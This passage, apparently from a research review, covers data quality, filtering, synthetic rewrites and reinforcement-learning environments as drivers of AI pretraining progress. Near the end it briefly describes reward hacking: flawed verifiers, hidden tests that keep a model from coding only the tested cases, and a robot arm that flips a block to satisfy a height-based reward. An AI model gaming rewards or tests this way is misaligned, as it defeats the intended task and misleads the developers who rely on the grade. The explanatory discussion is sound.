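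Mizrahi and colleagues trained 53 models per collection, with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each benchmark, they fitted a scaling law to the models' error on the benchmark's text and converted the predicted error into accuracy. They made one of their selections from Nemotron-CC, a cleaned version of Common Crawl with some machine-written paraphrases. It was worth 4.7 times the compute compared with the whole pool, but only 2.5 times compared with the tenth that DCLM-Baseline's classifier would have kept.

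### Seven years of recipes crossed with seven years of text

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how much training text has contributed to pretraining progress. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and include changes to the optimizer, the activation functions and how the network encodes word order. The text collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which filters scrapes of the whole web with a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

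Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied model size to find the split between parameters and tokens that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same collection. Every run used the same tokenizer and context length. They fitted learning rates to each recipe except OLMo-2, which comes with its own. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly of multiple-choice questions. Each point on the scaling curves is an average of at least three runs.

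At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text was worth 12.0 times the compute, or 1.51 times per year, and changing the model recipe was worth 3.7 times, or 1.24 times per year. Patel and Han also scored all 49 pairings of recipe and text collection at a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with one run each. A formula that adds one term for the recipe and one for the collection explained 88 percent of the variance in the scores. The remaining 12 percent includes noise, so few of the gains seem to depend on a particular pairing.

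Measured directly, the joint gain from a newer model and newer text was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times from 2019 to 2025. Multiplying the two separate gains gives about 44 times. Even when gains in score add up, the corresponding compute multipliers may not multiply, because the compute needed to gain one more point varies along the curve. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among changes to the model. Multiplying the gains they had measured one at a time predicted a total of 21.7 times, but all the changes together gave 7.9.

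Because of the shortfall, the share of the gain due to text depends on which upgrade is counted first. Suppose that both of Patel and Han's separate figures start from the 2019 pairing. Upgrading the text first gives a multiplier of 12.0, and the newer recipe then contributes a further multiplier of only about 1.25. Upgrading the recipe first gives 3.7, and the newer text then contributes about 4. On a logarithmic scale, where successive multipliers add up, text accounts for more than half of the joint gain in either order, but its share is 92 percent when it is upgraded first and 52 percent when it is upgraded second.

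The runs were also tiny. A budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is about one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's, and at 20 tokens per parameter it is enough to train a model on roughly 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText contains more than that, so the much larger size of the later collections could do little to help. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of better text for small models that had plenty of it.

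Small runs also fail to show much of the benefit of better model recipes. Patel and Han note that many architecture changes keep very large training runs from failing, or keep their memory and time requirements manageable. A change that makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP possible may have no measurable effect at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han also expect the real uncertainty in the recipe figure to exceed their error bars, because results depend heavily on tuning.

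The choice of benchmark also affected how the datasets ranked. The Pile, a 2020 collection that mixes 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the benchmarks, which consist of English prose questions that patents and code do little to prepare a model for. They expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different multipliers.

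### How much of software progress is data

Beren Millidge proposed a similar experiment a year earlier. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argues that forecasters should split progress into compute, algorithms and data, because much of what they call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their architectures and training set-ups are nearly identical, but Qwen3 is far better. He argues that matching it by training on the kind of text used for Llama 2 would take many orders of magnitude more compute.

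Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Newer training datasets contain huge numbers of mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions written to build the skills that benchmarks test. He suspects that Llama 2 would still outperform Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. He says his case rests more on experience in the field than on detailed evidence. The comparison between Llama 2 and Qwen3 is good evidence that architecture explains little of the difference between them, but it cannot isolate the effect of data quality because Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better.

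Gundlach and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 and attribute 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose value grows with compute. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, and the later shift to Hoffmann and colleagues' balance between parameters and tokens accounts for a 3.7-fold gain. They ran no experiments on text, but judge from published comparisons that most historical web collections are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency.

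The two results cover different changes. Patel and Han's grid starts after 2017, when the Transformer was introduced. They also chose the best balance between parameters and tokens for every recipe, which removes the gain from the later shift in that balance. Without those two changes, Gundlach and colleagues' total leaves 2.6 times for other improvements to models, not far from the 3.7 times that Patel and Han measured for recipes. Data can therefore account for a small share of progress since 2012 but a large share since 2019.

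The gains that architecture leaves unexplained can't be safely attributed to data. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 times is 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' total, and Gundlach and colleagues list data selection among the possible reasons for the gap. But their total is so sensitive to one slope that the gap could be as large as 45 times or disappear altogether. Their experiments also measure loss on web text, which can miss improvements that show up mainly in benchmark scores.

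Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects estimates of how fast software progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Four of them mainly concern pretraining: those from Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Aaron Scher, and Parker Whitfill with two co-authors. The table lists these alongside the two experimental results. Some of the ranges are 95 percent intervals, but Scher's is an 80 percent interval and Patel and Han's is one standard deviation.

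| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Published models |
| Whitfill and co-authors | 3 times | 2 to 40 | Published models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 | Published models |
| Scher | 20 times | 2 to 200 | Published models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | not given as a yearly range | Small experiments, extrapolated |
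| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 | Small experiments |

Estimates from published models infer progress from what labs happened to release. Some track how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Few models are available for this comparison, so a chance pairing can dominate the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which on its face implies a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, per year. Other estimates fit a statistical model to many releases. Both methods measure the combined effect of text, architecture and training method, so neither can isolate the contribution of text.

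Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. This is higher than most figures in the table, partly because it includes post-training. At that rate, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He finds it hard to attribute that much improvement to architecture, because the two models' architectures look fairly similar. He concludes that better data and changes that help at large scale were both important. To him, data seems the better explanation for the most recent year, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. But he is not convinced that data can account for the numbers, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still found very rapid progress.

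Agreement between yearly figures is also weak evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months and argues that they measure different things. One measures the cost of running models, not training them.

### Why large models may gain less

A data multiplier may not hold at every scale, which would make it harder to use in a forecast. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence of this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They trained models to match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million examples from the web. A popular filter that kept the best 10 percent improved average accuracy by 7.5 percent when training processed 128 million examples in total, counting repeats. The advantage shrank with more training, and beyond about 450 million examples the unfiltered pool did better.

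By that point, the model trained on filtered data had seen each example about 35 times. In Goyal and colleagues' formula, the exponent that sets an example's value halves after a fixed number of repeats, so a mediocre new example eventually improves the model more than an excellent one it has seen many times. The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found the same pattern when comparing text of different quality. As training went on, the top 10 percent of the text overtook a smaller, more select set, and loosening the filter worked better than repeating the best text too often.

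Repetition is only part of the explanation. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best filter loosens with scale even when models never see the same text twice. Keeping the top 3 percent worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, and keeping the top 30 percent worked best at 10²³. They fitted the best percentage to keep as

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOP. Taken literally, F reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where the filter would have no value left. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that another formula may fit better as the percentage approaches 100. They also found that the filter should loosen much more slowly when a developer keeps the model's size fixed and only adds training text.

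Mohri and colleagues tested whether a large enough model needs filtered data. They trained models on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same sample, continuing for many epochs where this helped. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the raw text than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the raw text eventually did better than those trained on any of the filtered versions. Adding twice as much text, with the words in each document shuffled, at first hurt a 330-million-parameter model but eventually lowered its loss.

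Their explanation is that a large network has room to process junk separately from good text, whereas in a small network the two compete for the same parameters. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several unrelated tasks. Adding a useless task does no harm if the model has enough capacity for all of them, but otherwise every added task takes capacity from the others. False statements can harm even a large model, because a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the mistake. Mohri and colleagues checked web pages on four academic subjects and found that pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one.

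A filter's multiplier should therefore fall as compute grows and drop below 1 once the two curves cross. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that a raw crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate of the compute used in frontier pretraining runs, so on this evidence filtering will remain worthwhile for some time. Mizrahi and colleagues' formula gives a much lower figure, probably because they started from a pool that other developers had already cleaned.

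Training small models on extra text to save on running costs could bring the crossing forward. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text. At that level, strictly filtered data would have to be repeated for dozens of epochs. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the 20 trillion that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule prescribes for a trillion-parameter model, even without extra training.

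### Quality as a term in the scaling law

If quality behaved like a stable multiplier, it would fit easily into the scaling law. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

where Q is the quality of the text, from just above 0 to 1 for perfectly clean text, and γ sets how strongly the loss responds to it. In their experiments, Q is the fraction of examples left intact. For language modelling, they damaged the rest by replacing half of the tokens with random ones. They used seven levels of quality, from 0.5 to 1, and three collections of 100 million to 10 billion tokens. The fitted γ was about 0.40 for language modelling and 0.17 for translation.

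Since D^β × Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, D tokens of quality Q are equivalent to D × Q^(γ/β) tokens of clean text. To reach the same loss as on clean text, a model of any size therefore needs 1/Q^(γ/β) times as many tokens and that many times as much compute. Under this formula the multiplier is the same at every scale, but the filtering experiments cast doubt on that stability.

For language modelling, the fitted β is also about 0.40, so γ/β is almost exactly 1. A collection with half its examples damaged is worth a clean one half its size and requires twice the compute. For translation, γ/β is about 0.7, and the half-damaged collection is worth about 62 percent of a clean one. The effective amount of text depends on γ/β, and this ratio supports the conclusion that models tolerate moderate damage well for translation only. Subramanyam and colleagues draw that conclusion for both tasks, because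 γ is below 1.

The experiments used one model size for each task, so they could not have shown whether poor text harms larger models less. Random damage is also only a rough approximation of the text a filter removes, since a badly written page still consists of real sentences.

*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a constant rate. Its formula treats quality as the density of information in the text and makes the value lost through repetition depend on scale. It can therefore represent what happens when a developer gives the best text more weight, and so runs through it sooner and has to repeat it. On new mixtures and on larger runs, of up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, the formula predicted the models' loss with an average error of 0.15 percent. A forecaster could use such a formula in place of a single multiplier, but would need to know how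 much text there is at each level of quality.

### One collection, many multipliers

A multiplier can vary more across tests than across scales. The selection that Mizrahi and colleagues made from Nemotron-CC had an average compute multiplier of 4.7. The multiplier was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 5.2 on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, but only 1.8 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. Science facts are concentrated in this way, whereas a model can learn to interpret pronouns from almost any text.

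Selecting data for one skill can also weaken another. A model trained on text chosen to resemble LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scored 26 percent on MMLU, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Choosing text to resemble MMLU raised that score to 53 percent but lowered the LAMBADA score from 76 to 59. The selection that did best on all ten target benchmarks together came third on 39 others, behind DCLM-Baseline, so its multiplier relative to DCLM-Baseline would be below 1 on those tests.

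Nait Saada and colleagues found the same conflict between benchmarks and loss. As they made a classifier's filter stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose, but the models' loss on the good documents used to train the classifier often got worse. The stricter filter tended to keep the documents least like the ordinary web, and these suited the benchmark better than the good documents as a whole did. In some cases the loss was worse than with no filter, so the same text would have a multiplier above 1 measured by accuracy and below 1 measured by loss.

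The multiplier for a whole training recipe varies just as much with the text used to measure it. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic compares its recipe with that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model. The multiplier is 21 on mathematics papers, 120 on computer science papers and 127 on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, so it differs by a factor of six even within mathematics. These figures combine changes to the architecture, the optimizer, the training objective and the training text, so they don't isolate the effect of data.

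### What the multiplier leaves out

Most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are different selections from the same Common Crawl. The twelvefold gain therefore came largely from finding better text in an existing stock, which they describe as using up a finite resource. They did not test text from new sources, expert writing or model-generated text. Their yearly rate of 1.51 times measures how quickly selection improved between 2019 and 2025, and extending it to 2031 would assume that equally large improvements remain to be found.

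The remaining room for gains from data quality shrinks as compute budgets grow. The top tenth of Nemotron-CC contains about 630 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a single training run uses all of it at about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of Chinchilla's compute. A developer with more compute has to repeat that text, accept worse text or find more good text elsewhere. A multiplier measured on smaller runs doesn't reflect this limit, because those runs never exhausted the supply.

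The selection method is software, so developers can apply it to any new text at little cost. Patel and Han report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could speed up this kind of progress by testing many filters on small models. But a better filter can only choose among existing pages. Once developers have found the best pages in the crawl, another twelvefold gain would have to come largely from text outside it.

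## Text that models write for other models

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, is the most direct attempt to turn compute into data, since a developer runs a model and gets tokens back. The tokens cost little, but it is harder to establish how much a model learns from them beyond what the original text would have taught it, and whose compute produced that extra learning.

### From a web page to a training set

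Most synthetic pretraining text starts from a real document. A developer chooses source pages, has a model rewrite them under a fixed instruction, checks the results, and trains a new model (the student) on a mixture of rewrites and original pages. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues varied these choices one at a time in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), generating over a trillion tokens. In their standard test, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewrites, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

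The instruction given to the rewriting model mattered most. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia gave an average score of 13.1, below the 13.8 of DCLM, the best unaltered web collection tested. Turning each page into a mathematics problem with a worked solution gave 15.3, and tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers also beat the web text. The rewriter's size mattered much less. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 27 billion, and even student models with 6.2 billion parameters gained almost nothing from a rewriter with more than 1 billion. If rewriting worked mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge, the larger rewriters should have produced better training text.

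Checking is the least rigorous step, except where a program can grade the answer, as with verified rollouts in reinforcement learning. Niklaus and colleagues compared two rewriters of similar size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. Every Qwen 3 output they inspected had a problem and a solution, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the variety of SmolLM2's text. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the same word.

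FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens rewritten by SmolLM2, took about 14,700 hours of H100 time to build. An earlier collection of 400 billion tokens, rewritten by a model with 70 billion parameters, took about 352,000 hours.

### A scaling law for rewrites

Cheap rewrites still use compute that could have gone into training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, worked out how much of the budget they deserve. Their formula adds one variable to the scaling law, the share R of training tokens that are rewrites:

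L = E(R) + A/N^α + B/D^β + F

F is Lovelace and colleagues' penalty for repeated text, and it is zero while original text is plentiful. The new element is that the part of the loss that no model can remove now depends on the mixture:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The weights λₙ and λₛ apply to two kinds of test text, the first closer to the original pages and the second closer to the rewrites. ρₙ measures how common the first kind is in the rewrites relative to the original pages, and ρₛ measures how common the second kind is in the original pages relative to the rewrites. The first logarithm is therefore the harm from removing original text, and the second is the benefit of adding rewrites. With the fitted constants, a mixture with 10 percent rewrites achieves over 90 percent of the possible reduction in E(R).

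The total compute is

C = 6ND + 4N_r·R·D

where N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. Each rewritten token takes 2N_r operations to read the original and 2N_r to write the new version. In the first set of experiments, the rewriter was SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the original text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. At 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the best student has about 290 million parameters, so rewriting a token takes about four times as much compute as training on it. At 10²² FLOP, the best student has about 22 billion parameters, and rewriting adds only 5 percent to the cost of each rewritten token. The best share of rewrites for general text accordingly rises from under 10 percent to 32 percent.

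Roberts and colleagues tested this by training 22-billion-parameter students on 76 billion tokens, using over 30 times the compute of the largest runs used to make the forecast. The student trained with 32 percent rewrites did best on general text, and its loss was within 1.1 percent of the prediction. The table gives the losses in bits per byte, where lower is better, and the share of rewrites that would be best if compute were unlimited.

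| Test | No rewrites | 32 percent | Only rewrites | Best share, unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 1.061 | 0.983 | 1.052 | 33 percent |
| Question answering | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.719 | 77 percent |
| Mathematics | 1.328 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 100 percent |
| Code | 1.042 | 0.587 | 0.529 | 100 percent |

The differences between subjects reflect what FineWeb-Edu lacks. SmolLM2 had trained on dedicated collections of mathematics and code, so for those subjects training on its rewrites helped more than training on the original pages. Even on general text, a third of the average improvement came from one of the 16 sources, a collection of computer code, while the loss on Wikipedia and ordinary web pages hardly changed. When Roberts and colleagues started from the stronger DCLM collection, the best share fell to about 8 percent and the gain shrank to a fourteenth of its previous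 size.

These results need not contradict Qin and colleagues' token effectiveness function, under which paraphrases are nearly worthless to a model with 7 billion parameters. The two formulas measure different benefits. Qin and colleagues estimated how many fresh tokens a paraphrase can replace. Roberts and colleagues had fresh text to spare in this setting, and their rewrites helped by adding kinds of text that were rare in the original pages. This is also why a small share of rewrites helped so much.

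A given share of rewrites lowered the loss by nearly the same amount at all nine compute budgets. Matching that drop with compute alone takes more compute at larger budgets, because the curve of loss against compute flattens. The fitted constants imply that, ignoring the compute used for rewriting, a developer with only original text would need about 4 times the compute to match the best mixture at 10¹⁹ FLOP and about 32 times at 10²². No amount of compute would be enough to match a mixture trained with more than 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is a long extrapolation, and a second fit that included more of the runs gave 1.75 × 10²⁴.

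### The teacher's share of the compute

The multiplier of 32 also leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter, SmolLM2. That took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times the training compute of the 22-billion-parameter student. Roberts and colleagues do not count it because many experiments share the same rewriter. Counting all of it toward one student would cut the multiplier from 32 to about 2.6, and dividing it among ten such students would give about 15.

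Every form of distillation has this accounting problem, because the student model learns from a teacher model that someone has already trained. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. Counting only the student's compute gives a multiplier of over 30. A developer who had to train BERT first would have used 103 percent of BERT's training compute to get a slightly weaker model, so the multiplier for that developer is below 1.

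Both figures are correct, but for different developers. A follower that can download or query a leader's model can reach a similar level with a small fraction of the compute, because the leader has already spent the rest. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so distillation alone can only give it a copy of its best model that needs less compute. Estimates of software progress that track how little compute later models need can therefore count compute that someone else spent on a teacher model as software progress. A forecast of self-improvement at the frontier should not extrapolate that part of the gain.

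A student can still do better than the model that wrote part of its training text. The student with 32 percent rewrites had a lower loss than SmolLM2, the rewriter, on 10 of the 16 sources of general text. The student had 13 times as many parameters as SmolLM2, and two thirds of its training tokens were original text, so the rewriter's level did not limit it. But SmolLM2 was a small model, far from the frontier, and it had been trained on about 11 trillion tokens. A leader needs to know whether a model can gain from rewrites when no outside model has more knowledge than its own training text contains.

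### A rewriter with no outside help

Roberts and colleagues imitated the leader's position in a second set of experiments. They trained a rewriter for one pass over a fixed seed of 5 billion tokens. To teach it to follow instructions, they fine-tuned it on another model's rewrites of 1,000 documents, about 7 million tokens in all. The rewriter then rewrote the seed many times, and a student of the same size trained on a mixture of seed text and rewrites. The students had from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and the budgets ranged from 3 to 24 times the compute needed for one pass over the seed.

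At every size, the best mixture beat the best run on the seed alone. At the largest budget, the 3-billion-parameter student reached a loss of about 1.16 bits per byte on a mixture with 71 percent rewrites. Trained on the seed alone with the same budget, it overfit severely and finished at 1.51, and the best saved copy from that run had a loss of 1.24. The cost equation implies that the student trained on the mixture read the seed about five times and 58 billion tokens of rewrites once. The students also beat their rewriters, but this is not a demanding comparison, because each rewriter had seen the seed only once.

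There is almost no accounting problem here. Training the rewriter takes one pass over the seed data, which would add a third to the smallest budget and about 4 percent to the largest.

The rewriters did not write well. Judges preferred SmolLM2's versions to every rewriter's, and one rewriter turned a leaflet on children's sore throats into a table that listed tonsil removal as a self-care step. Text with such errors still lowered the students' loss, which suggests that much of its value came from presenting the seed differently.

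The comparison may overstate the gain from the rewrites. Roberts and colleagues scaled their training settings from one short run, and the strong weight decay that prevented overfitting in Kim and colleagues' experiments might have improved the runs trained only on seed text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* reports a smaller gain over a baseline tuned that way, though its rewriter had learned from outside text.

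### How far a fixed source stretches

That experiment started with 164,000 web documents, about 200 million tokens, and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite each one up to 32 times. The loss of a 300-million-parameter student model fell from 3.55 to 3.41, the same drop as from having 1.48 times as much original text, and then appeared to level off. At 32 versions per document, the Llama model had generated about 3.7 billion tokens to match the effect of 96 million additional original tokens, or roughly 39 generated tokens for each original one.

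Arranging the same material better raised the gain. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text was worth 1.64 times the original data. Inserting explanations that link each part of a document to the next was worth 1.80 times and showed less sign of levelling off. Rewrites also improved ensembles of models, but self-distillation (training a model on text from an earlier copy of itself) did not. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes another way to postpone the plateau, which is to reward the generator for text that still improves the student.

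In fine-tuning, the limit has a simple explanation. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, fixed a set of about 2,000 questions in each of two subjects, mathematics and physics. They collected up to 32 correct answers to each question from a teacher model, then trained students on them. Suppose some step of reasoning appears in a fraction q of the teacher's answers. After r answers, the chance that the student has never seen it is (1 − q)^r. Common steps appear almost at once, while rare ones go on missing, and if their frequencies follow a power law, the student's accuracy is approximately

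P(r) = P∞ − A/r^α

The ceiling P∞ depends on the questions and the teacher. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the teacher, a Llama student's accuracy in mathematics rose from 29 percent with one answer per question to 39 percent with 32. Going from 16 to 32 answers added less than going from one to two. With a weaker teacher, which scored 47 percent, the students were levelling off near 34 percent.

The curves from Roberts and colleagues' 5-billion-token seed also flatten. For three of the four model sizes, the fitted limit for the best mixture is below the limit for the seed alone, and for the fourth the two limits are about equal. Rewriting therefore usually lets a developer get more from a fixed source, but it does not remove the limit in any of these experiments.

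### Whether processing can add information

A theorem appears to rule out any gain when the rewriter has learned only from the source. Let W be some facts about the world, X the text that a developer has collected, and Y anything computed from X. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Rewriting is a computation on X, so the rewrites cannot contain more about the world than the collected text already did.

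In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept the theorem but reply that it assumes a reader with unlimited compute. Such a reader could deduce every good chess opening from the rules, but real learners cannot. The program AlphaZero began with only the rules and needed thousands of hours of chip time to build up megabytes of knowledge about how to play.

They propose a measure for readers with limited compute. Among all programs P that run within a time limit, take the one that minimises

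|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much compute can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to the learner.

Only some computations increase epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly change state according to their neighbours. One rule produced repeating patterns that the models learned immediately, and another produced patterns so irregular that the models learned nothing. Under a third rule, the models kept improving as they received more compute. The programs for the three rules were almost identical and used the same compute, but only the third created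 much structure to learn.

Finzi and colleagues advise developers to choose transformations that are hard to reverse. This may explain why training in the long-document experiment worked best when each original came after its rewrites. Reconstructing a detailed page from looser versions is harder than summarising it, and the student may learn more by trying. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the related point that text from generators trained on the relationships between documents adds no information but makes implicit connections explicit.

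Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained models on nested brackets or a more elaborate kind of cellular automaton before training them on language. When this first stage took compute from a fixed budget, the models never reached a lower loss on natural text than models trained only on natural text, even when the text-only models repeated the same 100 million tokens. When the first stage received extra compute, it helped models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those with 1 billion. The reply to the theorem is sound, and rewriting produces usable structure, but for language the best results so far come from reworking real text.

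### Keeping original text in the mix

An older fear about synthetic text was model collapse, the decline in quality and variety that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models, generation after generation. Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to it in 2024. Finzi and colleagues cite work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues from the same year as part of the evidence that synthetic data is useful. Rewriting differs from repeated training on model output because every rewrite starts from a real document, and developers can keep original pages in the training mixture.

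Later experiments support keeping them. In each of Niklaus and colleagues' four formats, students trained half on web text did better than students trained only on rewrites. For tutorials, the average score was 14.3 with web text and 12.3 without, and most of the difference came from tests of common sense and everyday language. At the largest budget on the 5-billion-token seed, the largest student reached a lower loss when trained on a mixture than on rewrites alone or the seed alone. The student trained only on rewrites did better than the final, overfitted copy of the student trained only on the seed, but slightly worse than that student's best saved copy.

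The best proportion of synthetic text depends on the test. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text, and most of their benchmarks consist of questions. Roberts and colleagues' fit gives a similar figure for question answering, 77 percent, but only 33 percent for general text.

### Which shortages rewriting relieves

Rewriting poor web pages that a strict filter would discard can stretch the supply of usable text. Niklaus and colleagues trained one student entirely on pages with high scores for educational quality, and it scored 11.8. A second student, trained on half as much of that text plus rewrites of low-scoring pages, scored 13.0. A third, trained on the low-scoring pages in their original form, scored 8.8.

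Rewriting also helps when the source contains the right material in an unhelpful form. In the experiments with a fixed seed, rewrites improved the largest student's results in mathematics and code at every budget, although the rewriter had learned almost nothing from outside the seed. On question answering, rewrites helped only once the budget exceeded six passes over the seed.

Model-written text does much less for coverage. Guo and colleagues compared training sets of equal size that had either many real questions with few answers each or fewer questions with more answers each. In physics, using the full set of questions gave better results at every size. In mathematics, the number of questions made no difference in small training sets, but the full set gave better results in large ones. They also had the teacher model write new questions based on the existing ones, about four times as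 many. For the same number of examples, training on these new questions worked less well than training on additional answers to the real ones.

A rewriter can fill a gap in coverage if it has already learned the missing material elsewhere, as SmolLM2 had for code. This helps a follower with access to a better-informed model, but it doesn't help a leader whose text nowhere describes how to run a particular factory's machines, because the leader has no text on the subject to rewrite.

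## How a training environment turns compute into learning, and where that stops

A rollout is also text written by a model, so *The data black hole at the center of AI* treats reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation. Unlike a rewritten web page, a rollout is graded on whether it worked. The grades add information that the source text did not contain, so a model can get better at tasks that its training text never fully demonstrated. But grades are useful only if some attempts succeed and others fail, and they teach only what the task requires.

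### A coding task and its reward

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, defines a training task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe these three parts of the coding tasks they built at Surge AI, which sells training data.

The problem is a request for a specific change to a real software project, and it states the edge cases, the output formats and what must stay the same. The environment is an isolated copy of the project where the model can use commands to read and edit files and run programs. When the model finishes, the verification system runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and passes on the task author's solution, so it checks the requested change. The second set passes on both, so it catches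 damage to features that already worked. The model never sees the first set, so it can't write code that handles only the tested cases.

The reward is the fraction of new tests that an attempt passes, or zero if it fails any test of existing features. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new tests scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing features scores zero.

The tests have to be right, because extra compute makes a model better at the wrong task when the verifier is flawed. For its earlier model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek built coding environments from bug reports and their known fixes. It kept an environment only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none. Even valid tests can leave loopholes. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a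 blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it.

### From a group of attempts to a change in the weights

Mehta and colleagues had the model attempt each task eight times. Suppose that three attempts break an existing feature and score 0, two pass 3 of the 12 new tests and score 0.25, and three pass 6 and score 0.5. The average reward is 0.25. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

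advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are about −1.15 for the three worst attempts, 0 for the middle two and +1.15 for the three best. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens the model generated in the best attempts more likely and those in the worst attempts less likely. The update leaves out the tools' output, which the model did not write. Training also limits the size of the change, using the ratio of each attempt's probability under the updated model to its probability under the old one, averaged over the attempt's length. Once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the intended direction, the attempt no longer contributes to the update.

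In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, and training used the 128 attempts for two updates. The run took 108 rounds.

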